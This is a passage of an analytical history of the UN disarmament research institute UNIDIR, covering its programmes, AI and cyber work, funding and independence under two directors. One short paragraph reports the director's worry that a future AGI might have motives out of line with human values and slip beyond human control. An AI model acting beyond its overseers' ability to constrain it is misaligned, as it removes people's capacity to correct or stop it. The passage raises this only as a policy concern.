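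The resolution invited Guterres to propose an increase for 2022. He proposed $645,600, which was $364,900 more than the year before, and the Assembly approved an increase in December 2021, more than a year after Dwan left (United Nations). The amount proposed was a little under a tenth of UNIDIR's planned spending for 2022, and none of it was for research. It did relieve the core budget of some costs that voluntary contributions would otherwise have covered. In its December 2024 resolution, the Assembly was still concerned that UNIDIR relied "almost exclusively" on voluntary contributions.

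### How much of the design was Dwan's

The Board approved the research agenda in June 2018, about a month before the United Nations issued A/73/284, so Dwan was not simply following the published report. But the Board considered the independent assessment at the same meeting, and she presumably knew what it recommended. The move to multi-year programmes was therefore at least partly the assessors' idea.

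The Agenda for Disarmament had more influence on the choice of programmes. Three of the four correspond to its three priorities, and UNIDIR tied the fourth, on gender, to two of its actions. The Board met only about a month after the Agenda was announced, so Dwan either adapted her plans quickly or already had a good idea of what it would contain. She had good reason to fit the programmes to the Agenda, because she wanted the Secretary-General's support in a dispute over funding.

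Dwan's own interests show more clearly in the rest of the programme of work. In 2019 she and the Board discussed new research on three subjects: gender, the role of conventional arms in urban violence, and compliance with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The first two especially fit her background in peace operations. Her work on technology owed more to others. Sareva had already grouped cyber security with autonomous weapons and started the portal, Guterres had asked for dialogues on innovation, and the General Assembly had requested the yearly seminar. Another director would probably have set up a technology programme within a year or two.

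Dwan's contribution to the funding seems larger. Donors had conceded little on core costs during the 2015 crisis. In 2018 Norway and the Netherlands committed to funding whole programmes for three years, and the 2019 United Nations report attributes the agreements to their support for the new research agenda. The assessors and Guterres had recommended this kind of funding, but someone still had to persuade governments to provide it.

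## Robin Geiss: the growth of work on artificial intelligence

Geiss is a lawyer who specialises in the law of armed conflict. Before he took over UNIDIR in April 2021, he held a chair in international law at the University of Glasgow, and earlier he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross. He had written about cyber operations and autonomous weapons. He was the first director to inherit a technology programme that already included AI.

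### Five programmes, then three core areas

Geiss's first research agenda ran from 2022 to 2025. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) lists its five programmes as conventional arms and ammunition, weapons of mass destruction, security and technology, space security, and gender and disarmament. Two large projects ran alongside them, one on how people leave armed groups and one on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The five programmes included all four of Dwan's, so most of the growth in AI work took place inside a programme that Geiss had inherited.

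UNIDIR's next plan, *Strategic framework 2026–2030*, gives technology a higher rank by making the governance of emerging technologies one of three core areas. The others are conflict prevention and a single area for arms control and disarmament, which now covers nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

The programmes themselves have changed less. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) says that the Board of Trustees approved the continuation of all five programmes and both projects in 2026, although the gender programme had by then become "integrated approaches". The framework therefore shows donors and diplomats what UNIDIR considers important, but it did not in itself move staff or money.

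### The AI work

The AI Policy Portal applies the method of the older Cyber Policy Portal to AI. It publishes profiles of national AI policies and has a feedback mechanism to keep the profiles accurate as policies change, according to a project description hosted by the Paris Peace Forum.

UNIDIR reports combined traffic for the two portals. They had nearly 140,000 views from more than 26,000 users in 2024, and a little over 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users in 2025. Views per user fell from about five to about one. A visitor who opens a single page is probably not comparing national policies, though a change in how UNIDIR counts visits could also explain the drop.

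Much of UNIDIR's other AI work brings people together. In 2024 it started the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which includes companies, academics and civil society. UNIDIR describes RAISE as the UN system's first such platform on AI in defence. The same year it drafted guidelines for governments that want to write a national strategy on military AI. A fellowship for women working on AI received more than 250 applications from 90 states in 2025.

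UNIDIR has also supported the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which individual governments organise outside the UN. It advised the three successive hosts, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and Spain, and ran regional consultations in 2025 to prepare for the February 2026 summit. At that summit it launched the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for companies. The code is voluntary, so its effect will depend on which companies adopt it and whether their military customers start to ask for it.

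The summit hosts also fund UNIDIR. In 2025 Spain gave $595,556, the Netherlands $575,000 and the Republic of Korea $453,400, together about 15 per cent of voluntary contributions. Spain was a new or returning donor that year. The donor table does not give the purpose of these payments, and some of the money may have gone to research on other subjects. But governments that want to lead on military AI evidently find UNIDIR useful, and their interest helps to fund it.

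In March 2025 UNIDIR held the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. More than 500 people attended in Geneva and another 6,000 followed online, making it the best-attended event in the institute's history. It drew almost three-quarters of the nearly 9,000 participants in UNIDIR's four main annual conferences that year. People of 53 nationalities submitted more than 245 abstracts. Participants also used the conference to work on their replies to the Secretary-General's request for views on the military use of AI.

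A year later, UNIDIR's *Call for financial contributions* (2026) for the second conference put the reach of the first at over half a million people. That figure presumably includes everyone who came across the event on social media. The attendance figures are impressive enough, and they are a better guide to interest in the subject.

### The Watchtower and cyber security

Under Geiss, UNIDIR also tries to identify technologies before diplomats have to deal with them. On 27 October 2025 it launched the Science and Technology Watchtower, a three-year project with European Union funding. Staff and outside experts track scientific developments and assess what each could mean for weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and ICT security. According to UNIDIR (2026), three expert networks, one each on nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional weapons, were to test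 monitoring methods and publish regular assessments.

The Watchtower resembles the research on dual-use technology that Sareva wanted but could not fund. At its launch, a speaker explained how 3D printing lets people make weapon parts in many small workshops, beyond the reach of export controls.

Cyber security remained a large part of the technology programme. In 2025 UNIDIR ran 28 training activities on ICT security and international law for more than 750 diplomats and officials. It also started Geneva Cyber Week, which attracted more than 1,900 participants. For the UN's open-ended working group, it helped run the first simulation exercise for a directory of national contact points, which lets governments reach one another quickly after a cyber incident. More than 130 contacts from about 80 states took part.

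### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026. The date was well chosen because many of the people the centre hoped to work with were already in Geneva. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that states and non-governmental organisations met there from 15 to 17 June for the first discussion of military AI under UN auspices. UNIDIR's second global conference followed on 18 and 19 June.

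In *A new home for AI governance* (2026), a UNIDIR interview for the launch, Geiss described the problem as fragmentation. Governments discuss AI separately under arms control, human rights, development and digital policy, and the people in one discussion often do not know what those in another have concluded. He wanted to coordinate these discussions better, not merge them into "a single, unified framework", and to help officials who lack expertise.

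Giacomo Persi Paoli, the head of the Security and Technology Programme, set out the centre's tasks under three headings:

- knowledge, which means research on subjects such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision), biosecurity and the spread of AI weapons;
- dialogue, especially with the companies that develop and deploy AI;
- action, meaning training and practical tools, among them guidance on national defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms.

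He was also asked why the world needed another AI initiative. He replied that most existing ones deal with economic growth, human rights or digital policy, and few with war and international stability. He added that much of the best practice in testing AI and managing its risks comes from outside the security field, and that the centre could pass it on. The second argument is stronger, because military officials could use these practices and may not find them by themselves.

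The centre is partly a new name for existing work. UNIDIR calls it the "umbrella" for its work on AI, and its website (UNIDIR, 2026) lists the conference, RAISE, the industry framework and the AI Policy Portal under it. The page also lists eight team members. It is unclear how many of them are new, but a large intake is unlikely because UNIDIR had frozen the creation of posts in 2025.

Who funds the centre is less clear. UNIDIR's invitation to the launch reception (2026) mentions "founding partners" without naming them. *Italy among the donor countries of the new Centre of Excellence* (2026), from Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, identifies Italy as a donor and founding member. Switzerland and Pakistan hosted a briefing with UNIDIR on the morning or afternoon before the launch, but this does not show that they fund the centre. In the first quarter of 2026,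 UNIDIR also received $1.2 million from the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva, which had given nothing the year before. The timing is consistent with funding for the centre, but UNIDIR's accounts do not connect the two.

UNIDIR has since published two reports on subjects close to the centre's priorities. *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) draws lessons from ICT security for future talks on military AI, including how states might cooperate and build confidence. *Agentic AI and International Security* (November 2026) examines what agentic systems can do, the risks they create and how governments might strengthen safeguards.

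### Geiss's public views

Geiss speaks about AI more often, and in stronger terms, than earlier directors spoke about technology. On 21 October 2024 he briefed the UN Security Council on scientific developments and security. He mainly argued that policymakers have less and less time to react. He said that within five to ten years, quantum computers could make current encryption obsolete and quantum sensors could change surveillance and warfare. According to Global Issues' *The promise and peril of runaway technological advances* (2024), such sensors might detect objects underground or underwater. That would matter a good deal to states that hide nuclear missiles in submarines.

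He also expected major advances within a decade in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, as people do. According to UNIDIR's (2024) summary, he worried that it may be difficult to give such a system motives that match human values, and that once it is more intelligent than people, they "might lose the ability to govern or constrain its actions". The subject was unusual for a disarmament institute. UNIDIR's own research has stayed closer to weapons and military decisions, and the director's report on 2025 does not mention AGI.

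Geiss proposed that the Council hold yearly briefings on science and security, with UNIDIR providing expert advice. The same day, the Council adopted a statement that acknowledged the role of scientific development in its work (United Nations, 2024). In 2025 the Council invited UNIDIR to give two briefings, but on narrower subjects, one on AI at an informal meeting and the other on maritime security.

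Geiss returned to military uses of AI at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025. He called the present "a real-time experiment" in how AI affects societies, as quoted in UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025). He said strategic stability could suffer if governments failed to adapt while armed forces put AI into weapons and decision-making at scale.

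Geiss made his most specific proposals in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 30 June 2026. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) quotes him as telling the audience, "Machine warfare is coming." He conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now and called for pragmatic dialogue instead. He argued that states already broadly agree that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that people must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should have no part in nuclear command and control.

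Geiss then suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said he wished the United States and China would take it up. This is more ambitious than dialogue because the two governments would have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and each would have to trust or check that the other had not developed them in secret. Software is much harder to inspect than missiles, and Yang does not report a proposal for inspecting it.

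Less than five months later, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The agreement suggests that the slow diplomacy in Geneva could make more progress than his lecture implied. It does not really contradict him, since the talks cover only part of military AI and may not produce a binding text.

### Growth and strain

UNIDIR roughly doubled in size between Dwan's last year and 2025.

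| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 52 | 132 |
| Revenue (US$ million) | 6.85 | 12.7 |
| Spending (US$ million) | 6.09 | 13.6 |
| Voluntary funding without any earmark | about 16% | 7% |
| Contribution from Microsoft (US$) | 250,000 | 250,000 |

Of the 132 publications, 21 were translations. The other 111 are about twice the 2020 total, so output has grown roughly in line with spending.

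UNIDIR had 77 full-time posts in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and 20.5 of them were in security and technology. Conventional arms, the largest programme in Dwan's time, had 15.5 and weapons of mass destruction had 10. Excluding the director's office and other central posts, almost a third of staff now work in the technology programme. Some of them work on cyber security, so the share for AI alone is smaller.

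UNIDIR's funding has become less secure. Revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, while spending rose slightly to $13.6 million. UNIDIR covered the difference with funds carried over from earlier years, and its research did not suffer. But it froze new positions, shortened contracts for vacant posts and restricted travel.

UNIDIR is keeping the deputy director's post vacant to save money. A temporary officer several grades lower helps the director with outreach and coordination instead. UNIDIR pays researchers on UNOPS contracts in US dollars, which have lost value, while they live in one of the most expensive cities in Europe. The 2026 budget includes no pay increase, and UNIDIR admits that it may struggle to keep its best people.

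The forecast for 2027 is worse. On cautious assumptions, UNIDIR expects $10.2 million in revenue and $14.4 million in spending, which would reduce its balance to $6.4 million, or a little over five months of costs. New donor agreements will probably close some of the gap, but the centre, which describes itself as permanent, still depends mostly on temporary funding.

The subvention offers little protection. It was $786,442 in 2025, but the UN has applied a 20 per cent cut across much of its budget, and UNIDIR is asking for an exemption. With the cut, it would receive $629,154, which is less than the $718,582 that the two posts the subvention is supposed to cover, the director and the executive officer, cost in 2025. The first instalment for 2026 was $154,240, close to a quarter of the reduced amount, which suggests that UNIDIR may not get the exemption.

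Before the cuts, UNIDIR had hoped for a larger subvention. An assessment in December 2024 recommended that the subvention also cover a deputy director, three heads of programme and a head of communications. This would have let the institute keep its senior staff regardless of what donors wanted to fund.

### Donors and independence

In 2025 donors earmarked 44 per cent of their money for particular work and 49 per cent for a programme, and attached no conditions to the other 7 per cent. The share earmarked for particular work had been 59 per cent in 2024, so programme heads gained some freedom to choose their projects, but Geiss gained little. He has a smaller share of unrestricted money to move between programmes than Dwan had in 2020, and if governments want to pay for AI, he can't easily spend their money on nuclear verification.

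Hitchens argued in 2014 that a few donors drive the institute's work, and the Board repeated the criticism in 2019. UNIDIR usually responds by pointing to the range of its supporters. It counted 44 donors in 2025, from every UN regional group, and all five permanent members of the Security Council contributed for the fourth year running. This range matters for research on military AI because China, Russia and the United States would be quick to dismiss an institute that only their rivals funded.

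The argument is weaker financially. The five permanent members together gave about $859,000, about 8 per cent of voluntary contributions, including $20,000 from China. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, twice what it received from Washington. Half of the 40 voluntary contributors gave $20,000 or less. The European Union, Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Italy provided about 60 per cent of the total, so although the support is politically broad, most of the research depends on European governments.

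Microsoft was the only company on the list. Its $250,000 was about 2 per cent of voluntary contributions, too little to control the agenda. The concern is that Microsoft sells AI and cloud services to armed forces, and UNIDIR has written a code of conduct for companies in that business. UNIDIR needs their knowledge to write a workable code and their consent for a voluntary one, so some closeness is unavoidable. But UNIDIR does not have to take their money, and the 2026–2030 framework includes a plan to seek more funding from "selected industry partners" without explaining how UNIDIR will select them.

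UNIDIR also faces pressure from inside the UN. Under the UN80 Initiative, the Secretary-General's efficiency drive, it is to coordinate more closely with the UN's disarmament office. The Board discussed this in June 2026 and, according to UNIDIR (2026), the coordination was to take place "while preserving the Institute's research independence". The plan is milder than the merger the Secretariat proposed in 2012–2013, but UNIDIR is now defending its autonomy while asking the UN to protect its subvention.
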